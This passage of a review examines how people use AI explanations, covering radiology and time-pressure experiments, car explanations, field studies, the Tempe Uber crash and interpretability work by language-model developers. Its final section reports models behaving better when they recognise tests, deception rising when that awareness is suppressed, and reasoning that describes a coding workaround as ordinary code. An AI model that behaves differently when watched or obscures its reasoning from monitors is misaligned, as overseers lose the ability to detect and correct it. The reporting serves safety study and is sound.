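The radiologists who decided before seeing the model's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and revised about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the model. They seem mostly to have ignored the advice, although both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray on average. Buçinca and colleagues had hoped that people who had already answered would read the advice with more curiosity.

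Earlier research doesn't settle whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice is better. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which it slightly improved people's predictions and another, partly by the same researchers, in which it made no detectable difference. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version in which people saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with their first answer. This saves people from reading advice they already agree with, but if the person and the model make the same mistake, nothing prompts the person to look again.

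### Working against the clock

Unlike those experiments, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) put people under time pressure. Participants played a game in which they used sick aliens' symptoms and a list of rules to prescribe the best medicine for each alien. In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer. Others saw two timers, one counting down the session and one showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

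The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a reason, which players could check against the rules on the screen. The best medicine earned one point and an inferior one half a point. In the table, over-reliance includes following inferior advice as well as wrong advice.

| Help | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
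|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice and reason shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice and reason shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice and reason after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Advice and reason after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed bad advice much more often (*p* = 0.008), but their average score fell by only 0.03 points a puzzle, compared with 0.15 for people without help. The advice raised the average score by 0.11 points without time pressure and by 0.23 with it, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. People in a hurry may over-rely on a model more and still benefit from it.

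The best time to show the advice depends on what the task rewards. With timers, people who saw the advice first earned about 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for people who made their own decision first. Without timers, both groups earned about 0.6. A clinic that has to treat as many patients as possible might prefer to show advice first. The higher over-reliance when advice comes first would matter more if following one piece of bad advice could kill someone, just as high stakes can justify a long explanation in the break-even calculation.

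Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changed how the two kinds of help compared, but their results don't establish this. With timers, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster and over-relied significantly more than people who decided first. Without timers, neither difference was significant. Over-reliance rose with timers by 18 points in one group and 8 in the other, and a rough 95% interval for the gap between those increases runs from −7 to 27 points, which includes zero. There is good evidence that hurried people rely more on advice they see first, but much weaker evidence that hurry changes which design is better.

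Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to give a first answer and how long they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects in a picture. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, which seems to conflict with the preceding findings. The effect of hurrying the first answer depended on the task.

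These results may be compatible. A person in a hurry could keep the first answer she has, which is the AI's if the advice comes first and her own if she has already decided. Swaroop and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people start from the first information they see and stop adjusting sooner when they are short of time. Anchoring doesn't explain why over-reliance also rose slightly in their experiment among people who decided first. The timers may have caused that rise by hurrying both stages.

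*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of decisions in pathology, points in the same direction as Swaroop and colleagues' main result. It measured reliance on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement). Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 assessments in each case. People's confidence in their decisions hardly changed. This is only a comparison of averages, and agreeing with an AI more often is harmful only if the extra agreement is with wrong advice.

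People who have more time don't necessarily use it well. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were less accurate on them. Some cases are harder for both people and models, so the difficulty of these cases may explain both the extra time and the lower accuracy.

Swaroop and colleagues were interested in emergency rooms, but they tested online players and don't know whether emergency doctors would behave the same way. The players could see everything they needed to solve each puzzle, and the game was new to all of them. An experienced doctor might recognise a condition in seconds and need no help, or might misdiagnose it and have no time to reconsider. Every recommendation in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results show how people use the two together under time pressure, but not whether the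 explanations helped.

### Who gains from slowing down

Some people benefit more than others from having to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues split the players in half by how much they over-relied on the AI. Under time pressure, the half that over-relied more scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well either way and took longer when they had to answer first. The analysis was exploratory, so other researchers would need to repeat it before a company designed a product around it.

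A company could probably identify over-reliers fairly early, since players' behaviour in the first half of the session predicted which group they belonged to in the second. A short personality questionnaire couldn't identify them reliably. Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence that forcing functions help people who enjoy thinking hard more than they help others. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among these people, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. But on one part of the task, finding the ingredient to replace, both groups improved by a similar amount.

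People may also keep hurrying after the pressure has gone. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Pressure had no significant effect on over-reliance among those who saw the advice first (56% with timers and 51% without, *p* = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly without one, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If clinicians do this too, a hospital that tests an explanation only with rested staff on a quiet morning may overestimate how carefully people will read it after a busy hour.

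A system that gives advice with an explanation only occasionally, to save its users time, might also make them less critical of it. Some players received advice before answering on some puzzles, after answering on others, and not at all on the rest. Without timers, they over-relied on the advice shown before they answered more than players who always received it before answering did (*p* = 0.001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and they didn't find it under time pressure.

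### Telling a driver what the car is doing and why

The content of an explanation can also affect how people perform a task they are doing at the same time. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator for about half an hour. The students steered and controlled their speed, but the car braked automatically to avoid hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Before it braked, some students heard "Car is braking", some heard "Obstacle ahead", some heard a message combining the two and some heard nothing.

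Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst and went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard the reason went over it 1.06 times. If the message didn't mention braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to steering, which they still had to do themselves.

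The message with both parts was the safest, but students felt least positive when they heard it, perhaps because it was longer and gave them too much to think about. They felt most positive when they heard only the reason.

Koo and colleagues measured six aspects of driving and found an effect on only one. The messages had no significant effect on collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations or driving time. If the messages had no effect at all and the six measures were independent, at least one would reach *p* < 0.01 about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive, so a second experiment with older and more varied drivers would make it much more convincing.

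Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found nearly the opposite in a simulator study with 39 people. Drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards on the road. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and a person takes over when necessary, so Wang's drivers may have had to switch from listening to driving. Koo and colleagues' students were steering throughout, so a fuller message may have helped them keep control.

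That would be an example of the setting changing which explanation works best, but it is only a guess. The two experiments also used different messages and measured different things, and neither compared levels of automation directly. Du and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on anxiety, although in an earlier experiment, explanations given before a car acted made drivers less anxious. They suggest that their participants had less to worry about because the car did everything, but these studies also differ in other ways.

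### Explanations on real roads

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, evaluated explanations on real roads because passengers in a simulator know they can't be hurt. They focused on passengers of driverless cars. Work by the same group indicates that explanations matched to the traffic risk passengers perceive can improve their experience without increasing their mental effort. Kim, Hwang and colleagues, in *TimelyTale*, built a dataset for predicting when passengers want an explanation.

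People may want an explanation at a moment when they can't use it. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) surveyed people online about how necessary an explanation would be in different driving situations, and they mainly wanted one at critical moments such as near-collisions. A passenger is free to listen at such a moment, but a driver who may have to steer or brake has very little attention to spare, so her explanation may have to wait even if she wants it immediately. EASA also allows for explanations to wait when pilots are in urgent situations.

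*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports research on errors in autonomous vehicles' explanations. The research used simulated drives online because testing such errors on real roads could have endangered participants. The report warns that what people say about relying on a car may not match what they would do if they could be injured. Each participant also saw every scenario three times with different explanations, which may have influenced the ratings.

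Simulators let researchers safely introduce errors, including misleading explanations. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), participants wore virtual-reality headsets while researchers varied how specific a car's explanations were and how accurately it perceived its surroundings. But people may tolerate a mistake in virtual reality that would make them grab the wheel on a motorway. Road tests can show how passengers react to real traffic, but it is hard to study their reactions to misleading explanations in that setting.

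### Stakes, workload and human control

Fogliato and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that seeing a model's advice early influences radiologists less when the stakes are higher. The lead radiologist had classified findings as critical if the animal needed immediate care. When the model flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the advice at once reported it 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. For critical findings, seeing the advice early made almost no difference (67% compared with 65%).

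The radiologists may have looked more carefully when an animal's life was at risk. If so, people might need less protection against over-reliance in high-stakes cases than in routine ones. But the model also missed fewer of the critical findings (9%, compared with 18% of all findings), and these may have looked different on the X-rays. Fogliato and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing their results. A better test would show every radiologist the same X-rays and vary only the consequences of an error.

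To vary human control, Du and colleagues had the car ask permission before acting on one of the drives. People rated that car as less trustworthy than the one that explained its action beforehand and then acted without asking (*p* = 0.04). They also thought it less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But when they ranked the drives by trust, the two ranked about equally. The drives also had different events, so the experiment can't establish how much control people want.

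Workload is easy to confuse with the mental effort an explanation causes. Du and colleagues measured effort after each drive, but they didn't vary how busy the drives were. To learn whether an explanation works on a busy shift, researchers have to vary the workload and keep the explanation the same.

The evidence on setting is generally weaker than the evidence on time. A researcher can add a timer without changing anything else, whereas the stakes, the workload and the person's degree of control tend to change along with the task. Showing that a setting changes how well an explanation works also takes far more data than showing that the explanation works at all.

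For the air-traffic tool described earlier, the company needed roughly 90 decisions in each of two groups to detect a rise in the rejection of faulty recommendations from 50% to 70%. If explanations raised the rate to 70% on quiet shifts but only to 60% on busy ones, the company would need about 750 decisions in each of four groups, or nearly 3,000 in total, to detect the difference between shifts.

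The company could save time by having each controller work both a quiet session and a busy one. But if controllers carry their pace from one session to the next, as the players in Swaroop and colleagues' study did, the busy session could affect how they read explanations in the quiet one. It would be safer to hold the sessions on different days and have half the controllers start with the quiet session.

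## Field studies and a crash investigation

Researchers in a laboratory give every participant a prepared explanation, but in a company or hospital someone first has to decide whether to produce one and how to get it to a person with time to read it. Researchers have studied those decisions mainly by interviewing people and watching them work.

### Who uses explanations inside organisations

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, for an average of 52 minutes each, in industries including banking, healthcare and transport. They divide the people who work on making a model understandable into three roles, and one person can hold several. Builders design and test the model. Breakers look for problems using their knowledge of the subject, the business or the law. Consumers, such as doctors and bank staff, use its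 outputs.

What these people need to understand changes as the project goes on:

| Stage | Who is mainly involved | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Builders, subject experts, auditors | Whether the inputs make sense and are lawful to use |
| Building and checking | Builders and breakers | How the model handles test cases, which inputs matter, and how it compares with alternatives |
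| Use | Builders and consumers | Why it produced an output, and whether a fault lies in the model or the software around it |

Before a model exists, some builders and auditors in heavily regulated industries write a document together that describes each input and argues that using it won't break the law. A data engineer at a bank said that involving the compliance team this early made it easier to win their trust later.

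Model builders and the people their models judge also want different information. One builder told Hong and colleagues that the most important inputs were usually obvious, and that he learned more from the fifth or sixth most important. A US credit notice seldom lists more than four reasons, which may be enough for an applicant but would leave out the inputs this builder found most useful.

Once a model is in use, the people monitoring it may not know whether the model or its input data caused a strange output. An explanation of the model alone could mislead them. It might correctly show that a high debt figure lowered an applicant's score, but not that another program had sent the wrong figure.

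Hong and colleagues' interviews also revealed a conflict of interest within banks. The head of AI at one bank told them that its sales representatives want to approve more loans, so they look for explanations that could help turn a refusal into an approval. Tomsett and colleagues expected lenders to withhold explanations to keep applicants from gaming the system. If a bank gave these explanations to its sales staff, applicants might soon have them too.

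Hong and colleagues recruited people they knew in industry and then people those contacts suggested. Seventeen of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of the evidence about model consumers comes from people who build models. Consumers themselves, such as loan officers, might have described their needs differently.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied who receives explanations in practice. They interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who weren't yet using explanation methods, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations had used them.

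The main users of explanations were engineers checking their own models before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of local explanations in use. Engineers received them in five cases, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one case each. None of the eight went to a customer. The organisations judged all eight by mathematical properties, such as how faithfully the explanation matched the model, and not by whether anyone understood it.

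The organisations had practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked exposing private data. Explanations also often disagreed with experts' understanding of the subject, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern from its training data. Such a disagreement can help an engineer find a fault but may only confuse a customer. Many organisations had no method for deciding what an explanation should achieve, and some had come to treat explanation as a formality.

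None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using global explanations, which cover the whole model, outside research. McDermid and colleagues' planning table relies on such explanations when a regulator is approving a system, so in 2019 that advice had little practical experience behind it.

Most organisations in the second set of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. They were probably more interested in explanations than the average company, yet few explanations reached customers. The interviews took place before the Court of Justice clarified what companies must explain to people like CK, so lenders may since have changed what they provide.

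### Opaque tools in hospitals

People can also make little use of a tool they have. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital that used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently took the results into account, by working out how each result might relate to their own reading of the image.

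A laboratory experiment would probably have missed this, because researchers usually require participants to look at the advice. But the three departments, all in one hospital, had different tools, tasks and staff, so the study can't establish which difference led one department to engage with its tool.

*Unlocking the black box* describes similar behaviour among clinicians in Norway and Egypt, based on 28 interviews and observations. The researchers used scenarios in which a clinician's judgement differed from an AI prediction. Clinicians questioned the opaque systems, and did so more when they could get explanations. This suggests that explanations can encourage scrutiny instead of replacing it. But people may question a tool more thoroughly in an interview than on a shift. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues seldom changed a diagnosis they had already made.

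Duke's Sepsis Watch is a case in which a hospital adopted an opaque model and its developers deliberately gave interpretability a low priority. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die there, or roughly one in every 50 admissions. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the system works:

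1. A neural network assesses the health records of patients in the emergency department.
2. A nurse regularly checks a tablet that lists the patients at risk.
3. The nurse telephones the doctor responsible for a patient who is at high risk or seems to have sepsis already, and tells the doctor the risk category.
4. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment, the nurse tracks it on the tablet until it is complete.

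The developers had good reason not to rely on explanations. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis and don't fully understand why it develops, so it was unclear what a correct explanation would look like. The team instead tried to earn trust by documenting the model carefully, testing it on the hospital's own patients and working with staff. Sendak and colleagues compare the model to a blood test, which doctors use without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the result. Their view is close to London's argument that testing matters more than explaining the mechanism.

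The workflow also affects who could use an explanation. The nurse would see a chart on the tablet, but the doctor, who decides on treatment, hears about the patient by telephone. The nurse would have to describe the chart during the call, and a sentence about the patient's blood pressure might be more useful. A developer who tested the chart only on doctors looking at a screen would miss this problem.

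The evidence comes from two and a half years of work on the project. An independently funded anthropologist conducted 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. But the team that built and evaluated Sepsis Watch also wrote the study, and had an interest in presenting its choices as sound. The study did not compare Sepsis Watch with a version that explained its predictions, so an explanation might also have helped. A second hospital would have to run its own tests.

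### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer research mostly supports the view that clinicians don't need a model's inner workings explained, but suggests they often need more than a score. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software for predicting cerebral palsy in infants. The model analyses a three-minute video of a baby's movements and estimates the risk as a number between 0 and 1. Clinicians normally judge the risk from years of experience, and one described that judgement as a gut feeling.

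The team first tried to explain the patterns the model had found, but clinicians found these explanations unsatisfactory. A simple graph of the prediction worked better because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the system when they could evaluate its predictions in this way. The team discovered this by showing clinicians successive versions, which suggests that asking people in advance what explanation they want may not be enough.

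Only three clinicians and nine infants took part. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so the study shows what made the system acceptable to them but not whether it improved their decisions. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme don't have cerebral palsy. At that rate, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine had it (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), so the study provides very little evidence about how clinicians respond when the model misses a case.

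*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports slightly different findings from workshops and a pilot study. Clinicians found local explanations helpful, especially when these matched their medical knowledge, but said the charts could be confusing and take too long to read in fast-paced care. Regulators showed little interest in why the model reached a particular decision and cared more about whether clinicians could use the explanations safely. This fits McDermid and colleagues' planning table.

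Clinicians trusted explanations that agreed with them, which isn't necessarily good. A model can be wrong for reasons that sound medically sensible, and a clinician who checks only whether the reasons are familiar won't notice the error.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however easy it was to understand. Speed and cost then limited what was practical, and ease of understanding influenced whether people would trust, use and defend the system.

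These priorities help explain the pattern that Bhatt and colleagues found. A bank that has to detect fraud while a payment is going through may not have time to calculate an exact feature-importance score. But Evite and colleagues' preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it reports what professionals say they value. A bank's records of which models it rejected, and why, would be better evidence of how it makes the trade-off.

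### Why field studies can't isolate a cause

Field studies can show that people ignore a tool, have no time to read its explanations or disagree about what the explanations are for. Laboratory experiments usually miss these problems. But none of these studies can show how much difference an explanation makes. Suppose a hospital adds explanations to a sepsis tool, and the share of patients who get treatment on time rises from 60% to 70%. If the hospital also hired another nurse that month, either change could have caused the improvement. Staff might also have worked faster because researchers were watching them.

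The hospital could instead choose at random which alerts come with an explanation. Doctors might then learn from the explained alerts and handle the others better too, which would hide some of the benefit. Randomly assigning whole departments would reduce this problem but leave very few departments to compare. If the hospital gave explanations to one department out of three, that department would have the best results one time in three even if the explanations did nothing. With explanations in three departments out of six, those three would have the best results by chance one time in 20.

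*Better Together?* (2025) shows that a field experiment is possible even when the stakes are high. It tested algorithmic support for child-protection workers over several years and found that the support helped them take in new information about families. The experiment evaluated the support as a whole, and the paper identifies improving how the algorithm explains and presents its predictions as a task for future research. It therefore doesn't settle whether an explanation would help these workers.

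### The Tempe crash, second by second

A crash investigator may be able to reconstruct one case in great detail and work out what would have happened if part of it had been different, though she can't compare hundreds of cases.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes and prevent others, and doesn't assign legal blame.

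The timeline below combines the car's logs with video of the operator, as described in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar made the first detection, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified the woman and predicted her path | What the car or operator did |
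|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | Car continues |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, not moving | Car continues |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Car continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Car continues |
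| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Car continues |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Car continues |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, not moving, partly in the car's path | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking for a second |
| About 1.0 | 43 | Unchanged | Operator looks up |
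| 0.2 | 40.5 | Unchanged | Alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Unchanged | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### What the logs answered

The logs show that the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, so a failure to detect her can't explain the crash. The NTSB needed the system's design rules as well as the logs to explain why the car then failed to predict that she would cross.

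Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and could predict that a newly classified bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that a woman walking steadily across the road would stay still or move along it.

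The rules also explain the braking. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. It then waited one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the wait, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

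A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that both the wrong predictions and the limits on braking mattered. The car could have stopped within its own limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the system classified the woman as a bicycle in the next lane. If it had started at 1.2 seconds instead of waiting, it could have slowed only to about 30 to 35 mph within those limits, compared with 39 mph in the crash. But Tempe police estimated that the car could brake considerably harder on that road. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds would have made the impact much slower, and might just have prevented it.

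Video showed that while the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

The alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for an explanation of the system's output to help the operator, though an earlier warning might have helped. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own collision-warning and braking systems, but Uber's setup disabled them while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations with these systems active, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked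 perfectly, so real results might have been worse.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators didn't need to examine the inside of a neural network to reach these conclusions. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the company could have anticipated the danger without any explanation of the model.

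### What the logs left open

The published timeline doesn't explain why the system classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this partly to the lack of a crosswalk. But the NTSB also says the system could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The lack of a rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks therefore explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong classifications.

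Possible reasons include the bicycle beside her and the way her shape changed as she walked. An engineer could test these ideas by running the same version of the software on altered sensor data, for example with the bicycle removed. If the system then classified her correctly, the bicycle would be a likely cause. As with the altered maps in the eye-disease example, the engineer would have to check that the altered data still looked realistic.

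Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is evidence that the new version would have handled this crash better, but it contained many changes, and the test doesn't show which one corrected the classification.

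Uber also supplied the data summary and the playback that the NTSB used to build the timeline. Investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own modules, and the two were consistent. Volvo's modules held no record of how Uber's software had classified the woman, so investigators could not check that part of the timeline in the same way. A communication delay also made it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

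The NTSB could therefore answer most of its questions from the recorded inputs and outputs, but only by combining them with the design rules and the video of the operator. An engineer repairing the classifier would have needed more information. EASA's objectives on recording and version control would help with both tasks.

The logs were unusually informative because Uber's system worked in steps. It recorded a classification, a predicted path and a plan, so investigators could see where the sequence went wrong. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking might leave a record of only the images and the car's movements. The NTSB could still have established that the car failed to brake and that the operator was looking down, but it would have been much harder to find out that the system had detected the woman and repeatedly discarded the history of her movements.

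## Case reports from developers of large language models

A large language model is much closer to that single network than to Uber's step-by-step system. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) says that nobody programs such a model's behaviour directly, and that anyone who looks inside sees only vast tables of numbers. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, have found patterns of activity in these models, called features, that match concepts a person can recognise, such as hesitation. They found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found at most about 3%.

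Nobody can yet understand a large language model as a whole, so developers ask narrower questions, which depend on the stage of the model's use. Before release, they want to know how the model will behave; while it is running, whether it is misbehaving; and after an incident, what it did and why.

### Looking inside a model before release

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting their tests of its abilities and risks. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, for the first time. One use was to find out whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article, describes what the researchers did:

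1. They tracked the model's features during training and found that those for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger.
2. They found that these features were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail.
3. They weakened the features while the model was running, a technique called activation steering. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

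The last step, weakening the features, changed the model's behaviour. This is better evidence that recognising a test contributed to the good results than the features' activity alone, because features can be active during tests without affecting what the model does. Steering can also disturb a model in unintended ways, so it helps to weaken unrelated features by the same amount and check whether behaviour also gets worse.

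The analysis made the model's good test results less reassuring. Anthropic still called Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model by its own measures, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" three methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The first used features, and the second used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output. The third used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

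Anthropic's researchers then used features more systematically on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. They chose concepts in advance, such as deception and distress, and found matching features by comparing pairs of texts that differed in the concept. They then searched training transcripts for places where these features were unusually active, grouped the results and read them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos analysis, lists features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". This kind of search works well for finding known kinds of problems, but it can easily miss problems outside the chosen concepts.

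When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026.

Anthropic also rates each model's alignment risk, the risk that the model will cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, so the reason it gave was how models had behaved rather than anything its researchers had found inside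 them.

### Reading a model's reasoning while it works

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is convenient as an explanation because it comes at the right time and is mostly in ordinary language. But it may leave out what actually led to the answer, because the model produces it in the same way as any other text. Lipton had the same worry about verbal explanations that merely sound plausible.

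OpenAI relies on its models' written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the company's internal use of the model whenever the model uses tools, and alerts people who can stop the work. Another AI model is the main reader of this reasoning because there is far too much for people to read.

To find out how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, OpenAI uses tests that Guan and others published in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second tries to answer a question about what the first one did:

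| Kind of test | Example | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers add a hint to a question | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome | A coding task on which the model might cheat | Whether it cheated |

The intervention tests come closest to measuring fidelity. In a hypothetical test, a model chooses answer C in 20 of 100 attempts without a hint and in 70 of 100 with one. The hint clearly affects the model's choice, but about 20 of those 70 answers would probably have been C anyway, so researchers can't be sure that the hint caused any particular one. They can still check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint in about 50 of the 70.

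OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it identifies by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that identifies 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72, while one that raises an alarm every time scores zero.

OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. They did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and when it could read everything, but higher when the monitor saw only actions and answers.

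Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. On several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote more. It remained on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", where the added information changed Astra's answers but the reasoning seemed to justify them independently. A doctor might find that reasoning sensible and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

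Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did. A patient who saw only the answer was therefore better informed than with Sol, while a monitor that saw only the reasoning was less well informed. A single score for how well a model explains itself would not show this difference.

Some other differences probably mean little. On one test, Sol's lower score when the monitor saw only its actions and answers was mostly due to two cases the monitor missed. On an impossible coding task, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

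A more basic concern is that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the longest tasks a model can manage this way may now be about ten times longer. Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, so as models improve, it may reveal less about how they handle easy tasks.

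OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra on 3 September, states plainly that monitorability has decreased. It calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. It also says that OpenAI needs ways of checking alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. Putting alignment before monitoring is sensible if the alignment is good, but developers also use monitoring to find out how good it is.

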